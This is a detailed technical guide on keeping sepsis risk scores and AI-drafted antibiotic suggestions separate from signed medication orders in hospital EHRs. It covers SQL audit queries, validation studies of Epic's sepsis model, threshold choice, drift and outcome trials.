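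**The draft shows its origin and expires.** The signer should see that a risk score prompted the draft, when the model calculated the score and which data were missing. FHIR has fields for this information, including the `basedOn` link and a `supportingInformation` field that can point to the score. The signer also needs to know where the choice of drug came from. A hospital's own antibiotic guideline is a safer source than a model trained on past prescriptions.

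Schmiegel, Marchi and colleagues (2026), in *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies*, tried to build a model to help choose empiric antibiotics, using 2,986 infections treated at a German hospital between 2012 and 2023. The records did not include the suspected site of infection, so a medical expert had to derive it from diagnosis codes. The time of diagnosis was also poorly recorded, so the researchers used the time of the first antibiotic instead. The models predicted most antibiotics poorly, and they learned the physicians' prescribing habits, which do not necessarily reflect the best treatment. The researchers judged the models unsuitable for clinical use.

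FHIR has no timer for drafts, and its "validityPeriod" field only limits when a pharmacy may dispense a prescription, so the EHR has to cancel old drafts itself. *Status and Workflow Management*, a working draft from IHE, which writes guides for connecting health software, gives "expired" as a valid reason for stopping an order, and that reason also suits a cancelled draft. For a first antibiotic dose, one hour from the time of the score would be a defensible starting point, though no trial supports that figure. If the model recalculates every five minutes, the software has already replaced the score behind an hour-old draft about twelve times. A new allergy entry or kidney result should cancel the draft sooner. Drafts caught in an outage need a separate rule.

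**The pharmacy rejects anything unsigned.** The pharmacy system should apply the table above and also look for the signature event in the EHR, because an "active" status does not prove that anyone signed the order. It should not repair a faulty order. Under IHE's draft rules, only the party that placed an order may change it, and a pharmacist who wants a change sends a request back to the prescriber. The dispensing cabinet also needs to reject unsigned orders, or a nurse could take out the drug based on a draft.

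The logs should let an investigator trace any dose back to the order, the signer, the suggestion and the score, or trace a score forward to the dose. CDS Hooks supplies only part of this trail. The EHR can report to the service that a user accepted a suggestion or overrode a card, with the time and any reason. The report has no field for the user's name, so the hospital must recover it from the original request. The report also depends on identifiers that the standard makes optional, and if the vendor leaves them out, the EHR sends no feedback.

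The EHR does not report ignored cards, so a vendor who calculates the acceptance rate from feedback alone will get a rate that is too high. The hospital should keep its own log of each card the EHR displayed. It should also count accepted suggestions and signed orders separately, since a physician can accept a suggestion and then abandon the draft.

### One suggestion, message by message

In this hypothetical example, the 70-year-old man with a fever and falling blood pressure is on a ward at night. All the times and numbers are invented.

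| Time | What happens | Drug record |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The model calculates a score of 0.81, above the threshold of 0.60. The EHR stores it as score 4417 and pages the physician. | None |
| 02:16 | The physician opens the chart at the bedside. The EHR sends the service her user ID, the patient's ID and a read-only token. | None |
| 02:16 | The service returns a card that cites score 4417 and suggests one 4.5 g dose of piperacillin-tazobactam. | Proposal, on the card only |
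| 02:23 | She has examined the man and asked about allergies, and she accepts the suggestion. The EHR saves the proposal, creates a separate draft with a link to it, and reports "accepted" to the service. | Order, draft |
| 02:24 | She chooses to sign. The order-sign hook fires, and the drug checks find no problem. | Order, draft |
| 02:24 | She taps her badge and enters her PIN. The EHR confirms that she may prescribe the drug and records her signature. | Order, active |
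| 02:25 | The pharmacy system checks the intent, status and signer. A pharmacist approves the order at 02:30. | Order, active |
| 02:37 | The nurse scans the wristband and the drug, then gives the dose. The EHR records it with a link to the order. | Order, completed |

The hospital may have to ask its EHR vendor for the step at 02:23. CDS Hooks only has the EHR create whatever record the suggestion contains, and some products might put a draft order straight into the physician's list. That can still be safe if the draft stays unsigned and shows where it came from. But if the physician changes the dose, the edit overwrites the original suggestion, and nobody can later compare the two.

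Now suppose the physician examines the man and finds that he is bleeding internally. The messages are the same up to the card at 02:16. At 02:23 she dismisses the card and chooses "another diagnosis more likely" from a list of reasons. The EHR reports "overridden" to the service with her reason and the time. The EHR creates no draft, so the pharmacy receives nothing and the cabinet stays locked for this drug. The log has one score, one card and one override, but no order or dose.

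She might also accept the suggestion before noticing the bleeding, then leave the draft unsigned. The service would record the suggestion as accepted, although she never ordered the drug. At 03:10, an hour after the score, the EHR would cancel the draft and record "expired" as the reason. If someone tried to sign it at 03:11, the EHR should block the signature and show the latest score and measurements instead.

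### When the separation fails but looks intact

Each of the following failures can leave a record with the correct intent, an active status and a plausible signer. Searching across the logs can reveal these failures, which inspecting orders one at a time will probably miss. The queries below use SQL, the standard language for searching databases, and assume a table named `order_log` with one row for each drug that the software offered. Real table and column names will differ.

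**Preselected drugs.** A physician opens the sepsis order set to request fluids and blood cultures, and the antibiotic already has a tick beside it. She signs the whole set. A tick box that opens the order set, as in the design from Amusa and colleagues, does not show whether she chose each drug inside it. CDS Hooks permits something similar, because a service can mark one suggestion as recommended and the EHR may preselect it. The hospital should turn preselection off for drugs whenever a score has prompted the order. This query counts the signed orders that began with a tick already in place:

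```sql
SELECT order_set, drug, COUNT(*) AS signed_orders
FROM order_log
WHERE score_id IS NOT NULL
  AND preselected = TRUE
  AND signed_at IS NOT NULL
GROUP BY order_set, drug;
```

**Bulk signing.** Some EHRs let a clinician select several unsigned orders in an inbox and sign them together. This is convenient for routine paperwork, such as confirming spoken orders that nurses have already carried out. If drafts from a risk score appear in the same inbox, a tired physician can start antibiotics for six patients with one login. The next query finds every signature that covered more than one patient and included at least one such draft:

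```sql
SELECT signature_id, signer_id,
       COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id) AS patients
FROM order_log
WHERE signed_at IS NOT NULL
GROUP BY signature_id, signer_id
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id) > 1
   AND COUNT(score_id) > 0;
```

**Shared service accounts.** Software that connects two systems needs an account, and a project team may give that account broad rights during testing and forget to remove them. It is worse if the software logs in with a real physician's password, because the log then shows that physician signing orders they did not sign. A query of the log can look for signers who are missing from the list of prescribers and for signatures that came from a server. The list should come from the office that grants prescribing rights, because the EHR's own list of accounts may contain the same mistake.

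```sql
SELECT o.order_id, o.signer_id, o.signed_from
FROM order_log o
WHERE o.signed_at IS NOT NULL
  AND (o.signed_from = 'server'
       OR NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM prescribers p
                      WHERE p.user_id = o.signer_id));
```

**Interface engines that promote drafts.** An interface engine translates messages between the EHR and other systems, such as the pharmacy's. Some pharmacy systems use older message formats without an exact match for FHIR's intent and status. If a programmer has told the engine to fill an empty status field with "active", a draft can leave the EHR and arrive in the pharmacy as an ordinary order. The EHR's log is correct and so is the pharmacy's, which means that only a comparison of the two will expose the error:

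```sql
SELECT p.order_id, p.received_at
FROM pharmacy_orders p
LEFT JOIN order_log o ON o.order_id = p.order_id
WHERE p.status = 'active'
  AND (o.signed_at IS NULL OR o.signed_at > p.received_at);
```

This last search will also return orders that a pharmacist entered from paper or a telephone call, and a few whose times disagree because the two systems' clocks differ, so someone has to sort through the results. The searches for bulk signing and service accounts should return nothing, and even one result is worth investigating the same day. It is sensible to check all four searches before the system goes live by creating deliberate violations with test patients.

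### Language models that draft orders

An assistant built on a large language model can do more of the ordering work than a risk score can. With access to the EHR, it can read the chart, choose a drug and fill in the MedicationRequest.

Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *MedAgentBench*, a simulated FHIR record system with 100 patient profiles and 300 tasks written by physicians. Some tasks only required the model to find information, while others required it to act, for example by checking a patient's magnesium level and ordering a replacement dose if it was low. The best model completed about 70% of the tasks, with 85% success at finding information and 54% at acting. That model dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. A follow-up, *MedAgentBench v2*, reported a success rate above 90% with a newer model and better tools.

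At a 90% success rate, an assistant that drafted a hypothetical 200 orders a day would get about 20 wrong. Some of the errors would be harmless, such as a wrongly formatted field that the EHR rejects. A wrong dose in a well-formed order is more dangerous because its format would look normal. The benchmark is easier than ward work in that its instructions spell out what to do, whereas treating a septic patient requires judgement. But it is also harder, because no clinician corrects a model's draft before it is scored. The scores therefore do not show how often a wrong order would get past a physician and a pharmacist.

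Commercial products generally draft orders and leave the signing to the clinician. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, for example, picks out the orders that a clinician mentions during a consultation. In Epic, a widely used EHR, these orders remain unsigned until the clinician has reviewed them. Here the model mostly records a decision that the clinician has just spoken aloud. An assistant that reads a chart overnight and proposes an antibiotic nobody has mentioned needs more scrutiny. Its draft may look the same in the list of unsigned orders, so the label on each draft should show which kind it is.

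EHRs also offer programming interfaces that can create drug records directly. Oracle's *Create a medication request* documents one for its Millennium EHR. Before connecting an assistant to such an interface, a hospital should use the assistant's account to submit an active order for a test patient through the interface and confirm that the EHR refuses the order.

An AI assistant often works inside the clinician's own session, and if it uses the clinician's login, it may inherit the right to sign orders. It should have a separate account that can only create drafts, with no access to the badge, PIN or password that completes a signature. The log should record the model's version, the instructions it received and its original draft, so that a reviewer can see what the clinician changed before signing.

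## Testing a sepsis score before and after it goes live

Separate record types and a fresh login keep a suggestion from becoming an order, however accurate the score behind it is. The hospital has to measure that accuracy itself, because the vendor's figures come from other hospitals' patients and may use a different definition of sepsis. To test the score locally, the hospital defines sepsis and its time of onset, discards scores that came after clinicians had already acted, runs the model without showing anyone the results, and then chooses a threshold.

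### Deciding what counts as sepsis, and when it began

No single test proves that a patient had sepsis, so researchers apply a set of rules to the patient's record. Three sets are common in the United States. Sepsis-3, which follows the 2016 definition, requires a suspected infection with new organ dysfunction. SEP-1 comes from CMS's measure of hospital quality and combines signs of inflammation from older definitions with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment.

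In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied all three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. They tested version 2 of the sepsis score from Epic, the EHR vendor. The PPVs below are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

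| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Every row uses the same model and patients. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Sepsis-3, largely because fewer than half as many patients meet it. A salesperson could truthfully quote the 0.94 and the 11.4% together, so the hospital should choose its definition before it sees any results. Physicians should also check the computer's labels against a sample of full records. Dutta and colleagues checked 35 records, enough to catch a programming mistake but too few to show how often the definition itself is wrong.

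The time of onset matters as much as the definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) set onset at the moment a patient first met the Sepsis-3 criteria, which required a culture order, at least two doses of antibiotics, and a two-point rise in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score of how well the organs are working. Suppose a physician orders cultures at 09:00, the risk score crosses its alert threshold at 10:00, and the SOFA score rises at 12:00. By this rule, the alert comes two hours before sepsis, but an hour after the physician started to act.

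Testing a score against Sepsis-3 also leaves out the patients who most need an alert, those whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, because the definition requires cultures and antibiotics.

### Scores that repeat what clinicians already suspect

A physician who orders blood cultures and an antibiotic already suspects an infection. If the model uses those orders as inputs, its score will rise because of the physician's suspicion. The score will look accurate against the final diagnosis, but the physician will learn nothing new from it. Machine-learning researchers call this problem leakage.

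The first version of Epic's model had antibiotics among its inputs. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, its developers also defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to find the cases clinicians had found, at about the time they found them.

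To check for leakage, the hospital discards every score that came after the first relevant order and recalculates the accuracy. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier test in which this reduced the first version's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied when they stopped counting scores at the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order.

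At Mass General Brigham, the Sepsis-3 figure did not fall when the researchers kept only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. The paper's discussion nevertheless reports no significant loss before clinicians recognised sepsis. That seems too generous, because a lactate test is often the first thing clinicians order when they suspect sepsis. Version 2 still uses data on drugs given and procedures performed, so a hospital should repeat the check separately for each type of order.

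### Running the model silently

In a silent run, the model scores real patients as their data arrive, but the EHR stores the scores without showing them to clinicians. Mass General Brigham ran its model this way from 17 March to 31 August 2024, scoring patients every 15 minutes. It had trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from 2023 and used none of them in the test.

Replaying old records is quicker than a silent run, but those records include late results and corrections that the live model would not have had. A silent run uses only the data available at the time. It also leaves treatment unchanged because no one sees the alerts.

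The run has to include about 250 septic patients to estimate a sensitivity near 80% to within five percentage points. If 2.9% of encounters involve sepsis, that means about 8,500 encounters, and more if the hospital wants separate figures for the wards and the emergency department. A small hospital may need a year or have to pool its results with other hospitals. The results apply only to the version and settings tested, so the hospital has to repeat the test if the vendor retrains the model.

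### Choosing the threshold

Epic's score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, so hospitals have to choose the alert threshold from the silent run. In the Mass General Brigham data, a threshold of 9 caught 82.4% of the Sepsis-3 cases. It also flagged 21.2% of all encounters, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals, and staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the threshold with the best balance was 18, which caught 69.4% of cases with 5.1 assessments per case found but flagged more than a third of those patients.

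Raising the threshold also shortens the warning time, because a patient's score usually takes time to climb. In a five-hospital comparison covered by TechTarget, the first version of Epic's sepsis model was more accurate than older scoring systems at high thresholds, but less timely. In *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic replied that each hospital chooses its own threshold and that a lower one would produce earlier alerts. Epic is right, but a lower threshold also produces more false alarms.

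A hospital can estimate how many patients staff can assess properly in a shift, find the threshold that flags about that many, and then count the septic patients it misses. If it misses too many, the hospital needs more staff for the alerts or a different tool. At Mass General Brigham, no threshold brought the PPV above 50%, so a physician who agreed with every alert would have been wrong more often than right.

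### The first Epic model at Michigan

The PPV of 12% that critics of sepsis scores often quote comes from Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. The main accuracy figures follow from these four numbers:

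- Septic patients flagged: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843
- Sensitivity: 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%
- PPV: 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%
- Flagged patients for each true case: 6,971 ÷ 843 = 8.3

The model flagged 6,971 patients, of whom 843 had sepsis and 6,128 did not. Clinicians were already treating most of the 843, so that number overstates the model's usefulness. Only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in every 38 patients flagged.

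The AUROC in the study was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. The difference matters little in practice for a hospital, because a model can perform as its information sheet describes and still fail to find patients whom the staff have missed.

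These results describe an old model and patients from 2018 and 2019, so they are not a fair estimate of version 2. They are still relevant to hospitals that never upgraded. More than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, according to Epic figures reported in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues.

### How the time window changes the result

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested version 1 on 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Physicians and nurses saw an alert in 7,183 of them. The researchers calculated the results for sepsis at any time during the hospital stay and again for sepsis within six hours of the alert.

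| | Whole stay | Within six hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerted patients with sepsis | 2,253 | 550 |
| Alerted patients counted as false alarms | 4,930 | 6,633 |
| PPV | 31.4% | 7.6% |
| Sensitivity | 41.5% | 14.7% |

The alerts are the same in both columns. The PPV falls because the second calculation counts 1,703 patients who had sepsis outside the six-hour window as false alarms. It also leaves them out of the total number of septic patients, which inflates the sensitivity. If they are included, the alert found, within the six-hour window, 550 of 5,433 septic patients, or 10%.

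Either window can be valid, depending on what the alert is for. If the alert puts a patient on a watch list, it may count as correct when the patient develops sepsis three days later. If it opens a draft order for piperacillin-tazobactam, the physician needs to know whether the patient has sepsis now, and only the short window helps with that.

The median warning time was zero, and in half of the 2,253 encounters the alert appeared after sepsis had begun. Part of this delay may come from the display, because the alert appeared only when someone opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6. A hospital should therefore log both when the score reached the threshold and when a clinician saw the alert. Readers should treat the paper's timing figures with some caution, because the text gives 1,126 alerts in the six hours before sepsis and the table gives 550.

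For comparison, the researchers simulated a random alert. Its specificity was 95.5%, compared with 95.3% for the real alert, and the two had almost the same negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who do not have sepsis). When fewer than 4% of patients have a condition, almost any alert that rarely fires will score well on both measures, so they are poor evidence of quality in a sales presentation.

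### What newer studies add

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues is the largest test of version 2 so far, with 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. All four had adjusted the model to their own past data. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold to catch 60% of septic patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
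| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC, whole stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV, whole stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV, each score, next 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Septic patients excluded in first hour | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Most of the patients version 2 flagged still did not have sepsis.

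The last row is easy to overlook. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour unless a blood count was available, and they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour. At Michigan, this excluded almost a third of septic patients. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. Clinicians need to be able to recognise septic shock on arrival without the score.

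The fourth row counts every score separately. The model produces one every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays four days has almost 400. By this count, staff would see 21 to 35 scores above the threshold for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Many of these would be repeat alerts for the same patient, which a hospital can suppress.

In a preprint not yet peer reviewed, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a much bigger difference between the two ways of counting. They ran version 2 silently, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5% when they counted by hospitalization. When they counted each score separately, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

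The researchers attribute much of the difference to the usual testing method, which takes a septic patient's highest score in the hours before onset and ignores earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but most of those stays are short and leave little time for a false alarm. The AUROC of 0.62 may be too low as a general estimate, since the other 2026 studies found 0.75 or more with locally trained models and somewhat different methods. When the researchers also muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. But the AUROC doesn't account for whether a nurse examined the patient after the first alert, in which case muting later alerts might have done little harm.

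A meta-analysis from Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, is less favourable to Epic's sepsis model. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, it covered several Epic models in 22 studies at 34 sites, and the pooled AUROC for sepsis was 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models and pointed to the four-system study of version 2. That reply is fair, because the search for studies ended in August 2025, but a hospital that still runs version 1 should take the 0.65 seriously.

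Other vendors' and hospitals' models have had mixed results too. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 past encounters at four emergency department sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, ranged from 0.177 to 0.252. So Sepsis Watch ranked patients very well in a new setting, but at most thresholds it would still have produced several false alarms for each true one. The team included Duke researchers and the data came from 2020 and 2021, so a hospital that buys the model today should still run it silently first.

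Children are a harder case because so few have sepsis. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a test at two paediatric emergency departments, where 1,114 of 331,061 visits after the launch (0.34%) involved sepsis. The model performed worse than its vendor had reported. At that rate of sepsis, even a score with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the figures in the invented example of 1,000 patients, would have a PPV of less than 3%, so staff would assess about 38 children to find one with sepsis.

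### Why hospitals get different results

Some of the variation comes from the patients. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of version 1 that covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Such patients often show signs of sepsis for other reasons, which makes the septic ones harder to pick out.

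A sepsis score's accuracy can also vary between departments of the same hospital. Dutta and colleagues tested predictions of sepsis in the next eight hours and found an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Testing a score in the emergency department therefore doesn't show how well it will work on a medical ward.

PPV can move in the opposite direction from AUROC. In the four-system study, MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but Oregon Health & Science had the best PPV because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. Ranking hospitals on either figure alone would therefore be misleading.

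The same threshold can have very different effects at different hospitals, partly because they differ in how quickly they run a first blood count and how often nurses record vital signs. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of septic patients at Michigan, while Emory could catch the same share with a threshold of 37. Copying another hospital's threshold is therefore unsafe, even with the same product and version.

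### Drift, and why a successful alert spoils the data

A model's accuracy can change after it goes live, which researchers call drift. This can happen when the laboratory buys a new analyser, the EHR team renames a field, or the hospital opens a cancer unit. Dutta and colleagues calculated accuracy for each week of their silent run and found no drift, but the run lasted less than six months and nobody changed the model during that time.

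Every week, the hospital can plot the share of patients flagged, the average score and the share of missing inputs. A sudden jump in any of them is a reason to check the data feed. Sensitivity and PPV take longer to measure, because someone has to establish which patients had sepsis.

Once clinicians see the alerts, that last step becomes unreliable. Suppose the score flags 100 patients and 20 of them have sepsis, so the true PPV is 20%. The alerts lead physicians to order cultures and antibiotics for 30 of the other 80. Ten of those 30 have organ dysfunction from another cause, such as dehydration, and now meet the Sepsis-3 rule. The measured PPV rises to 30%, although the model is no better.

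The measured PPV can also be too low. If alerts lead to early antibiotics that keep 5 of the 20 septic patients from developing organ dysfunction, those patients no longer meet the rule. The hospital counts their alerts as false alarms, and the measured PPV falls to 15%.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that live alerts may have inflated version 2's accuracy. But they point out that sepsis rates at the four sites stayed close to earlier levels, and that clinicians there had already been receiving alerts from version 1. The stable sepsis rates are weaker reassurance than they seem, because extra labels and prevented cases could partly cancel out. The comparison between versions may also favour version 2, because only its alerts were visible while version 1 ran in the background.

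No standard method solves this problem, but a hospital can reduce it. When it introduces the score, it can keep some randomly chosen wards in silent mode for a few months and compare them with the wards where staff see the alerts. Later, physicians who do not know which patients the score flagged can review a sample of charts. The sample should include unflagged patients, especially those who received antibiotics or moved to intensive care, or the review will not find the cases the score missed. When a new version arrives, the hospital can run it silently beside the old one, although the old version's alerts will still influence the records.

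The hospital should keep the original silent run as a reference and be wary of retraining the model on records from after the launch, since the model would learn partly from the effects of its own alerts.

### What developers have to disclose

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certified EHR software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out one criterion, which covers predictive models. It requires support for "source attributes", the facts about a model that its users should be able to see.

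HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the information developers had to provide by the end of 2024, including the model's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users had to be able to open a plain-language version from within the software. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label.

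These duties end on 28 December 2026. On that date, a new federal rule, HTI-5, removes every source-attribute requirement for decision support and the requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive models, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

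ONC may be right that few clinicians read the disclosures. The people who choose and test the score still need the information, though, and from 28 December they will have to obtain it through the contract. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may also have duties under FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws. For a sepsis score, the contract should require the vendor to provide:

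- the version number, and notice before any change to the model;
- the definition of sepsis and the time of onset that the developers used;
- every input, with orders, drugs and procedures marked separately;
- the hospitals, dates and types of patient in the training and test data;
- accuracy by type of unit and for more than one time window;
- known gaps, such as unreliable scores in the first hour;
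- permission to run the model silently, publish the results and turn it off.

### When to switch a score off

Before launch, when nobody has a success to defend, a hospital should set its criteria for switching the score off. The criteria below are reasonable starting points, but no trial has established them.

| What the hospital finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The data feed fails, or the share of patients flagged doubles or halves without a clinical reason | Stop the alerts the same day |
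| The PPV is clearly below the minimum that clinicians agreed before launch | Return to silent mode, then change the threshold or retrain |
| Clinicians had already acted on nearly all the septic patients whom the score flagged | Switch the alerts off, even if the AUROC is high |
| The score misses many more cases in one unit or group of patients | Stop relying on it there and investigate |
| The vendor changes the model | Run the new version silently before it replaces the old one |
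| Nobody has measured the accuracy for a year | Return to silent mode until someone does |

"Clearly below" has to allow for chance. If reviewers examine 100 flagged patients and find that 12 had sepsis, the true PPV could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%. A hospital with a minimum of 15% would need to review more charts before concluding that the score had failed. It would not need to wait for more reviews before acting on a broken data feed, because the scores may describe the wrong patient or the wrong day.

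Hospitals are most likely to omit the third criterion, because the problem does not show up in the usual accuracy figures. In the 2021 Michigan study, it would have drawn attention to the 183 of 6,971 flagged patients who had sepsis and had not yet received antibiotics when the model flagged them. Whether finding these patients was worth the work depends partly on how many of them an alert would have helped to survive.

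Switching off the score should normally mean hiding its alerts while the model continues to score patients. The hospital can then test a repair on records that the alerts have not influenced. The EHR should cancel any unsigned draft orders that the score prompted. Staff need to know that the alerts have stopped, or they may take an empty screen as a sign that their patients are well. One named person on every shift should have the authority to switch off the score without waiting for the vendor.

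## What sepsis alerts have done for patients

A hospital cannot tell from a sepsis score's accuracy alone whether patients do better when staff see it. Even a crude alert may help if it brings a nurse back to the bedside sooner. To measure the benefit, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians saw alerts with similar patients whose clinicians did not. In several studies, clinicians who saw alerts ordered more tests or gave antibiotics somewhat sooner. Whether fewer patients died is less certain, and the largest reported falls in deaths come from studies without randomisation.

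### The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia

The largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts on hospital wards, called SCREEN, tested an alert that used no machine learning (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*). The alert was triggered when a patient had at least two of the three bedside signs in the qSOFA score: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial included 60,055 patients at five hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021.

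The researchers randomised wards instead of patients. The software calculated the alert on all 45 wards from the start but hid it from staff. About every two months, the researchers made it visible on another five wards, in random order, until every ward had it. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare wards with and without the alert during the same months. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert notified the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team of possible sepsis, and the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it. According to NEJM Journal Watch, ward clinicians also received training on the alerts, so the trial tested the alert and the training together.

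After statistical adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 7% to 23%. The raw death rates were nearly equal. Critical Care Reviews reports 937 deaths among 29,442 patients with the alert (3.2%) and 961 among 30,613 without it (3.1%).

Both results can be correct, because most patients with the alert came late in the trial, during the pandemic. The following invented numbers show how this works.

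| | Without alert | With alert |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early months | 20 of 800 died (2.5%) | 4 of 200 died (2.0%) |
| Late months | 10 of 200 died (5.0%) | 32 of 800 died (4.0%) |
| Whole trial | 30 of 1,000 died (3.0%) | 36 of 1,000 died (3.6%) |

The alert lowers mortality by a fifth in each period, but it looks harmful when the periods are combined. SCREEN needed some adjustment for the pandemic, since 11.8% of its patients with the alert had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The estimated benefit therefore depends on how well the statistical model separates the alert's effect from the pandemic's.

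The trial has other weaknesses. Clinicians knew whether their ward had the alert, and some patients on silent wards were exposed to it, probably because they had moved between wards. That exposure would make a real benefit look smaller. The researchers also counted anyone who left hospital alive as a survivor, even if the patient died at home a week later.

### Randomised trials in emergency departments

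Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) tested a machine-learning alert in one emergency department in Thailand. They randomised by shift, so staff saw the alerts on a screen during some shifts and followed the usual process during others. The analysis covered 574 patients with sepsis. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60% in the other group. The median time to antibiotics was only about four minutes shorter in the alert group, at 46 minutes compared with 50.

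Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, point out that the Thai researchers did not account for the grouping of patients by shift when they estimated the time saved. Patients on the same shift share staff and a queue, so treating them as unrelated makes the estimate look more certain than it should. The trial was also far too small to show an effect on deaths.

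The first version of Epic's model performed very poorly at Michigan, but in a randomised test at MetroHealth in Ohio, patients did better when clinicians saw its alerts. From August to December 2019, clinicians saw the alerts for 285 emergency patients, while the software recorded but silenced them for another 313 (ContagionLive, *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*). *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days, compared with 22.5).

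The MetroHealth alert also notified a pharmacist, so the trial cannot show how much of the 42 minutes came from the prediction and how much from a pharmacist who was expecting the order. A hospital that bought the same model but didn't notify a pharmacist might get a smaller benefit. The analysis included only patients with sepsis, so it does not show how many patients without sepsis received antibiotics they didn't need.

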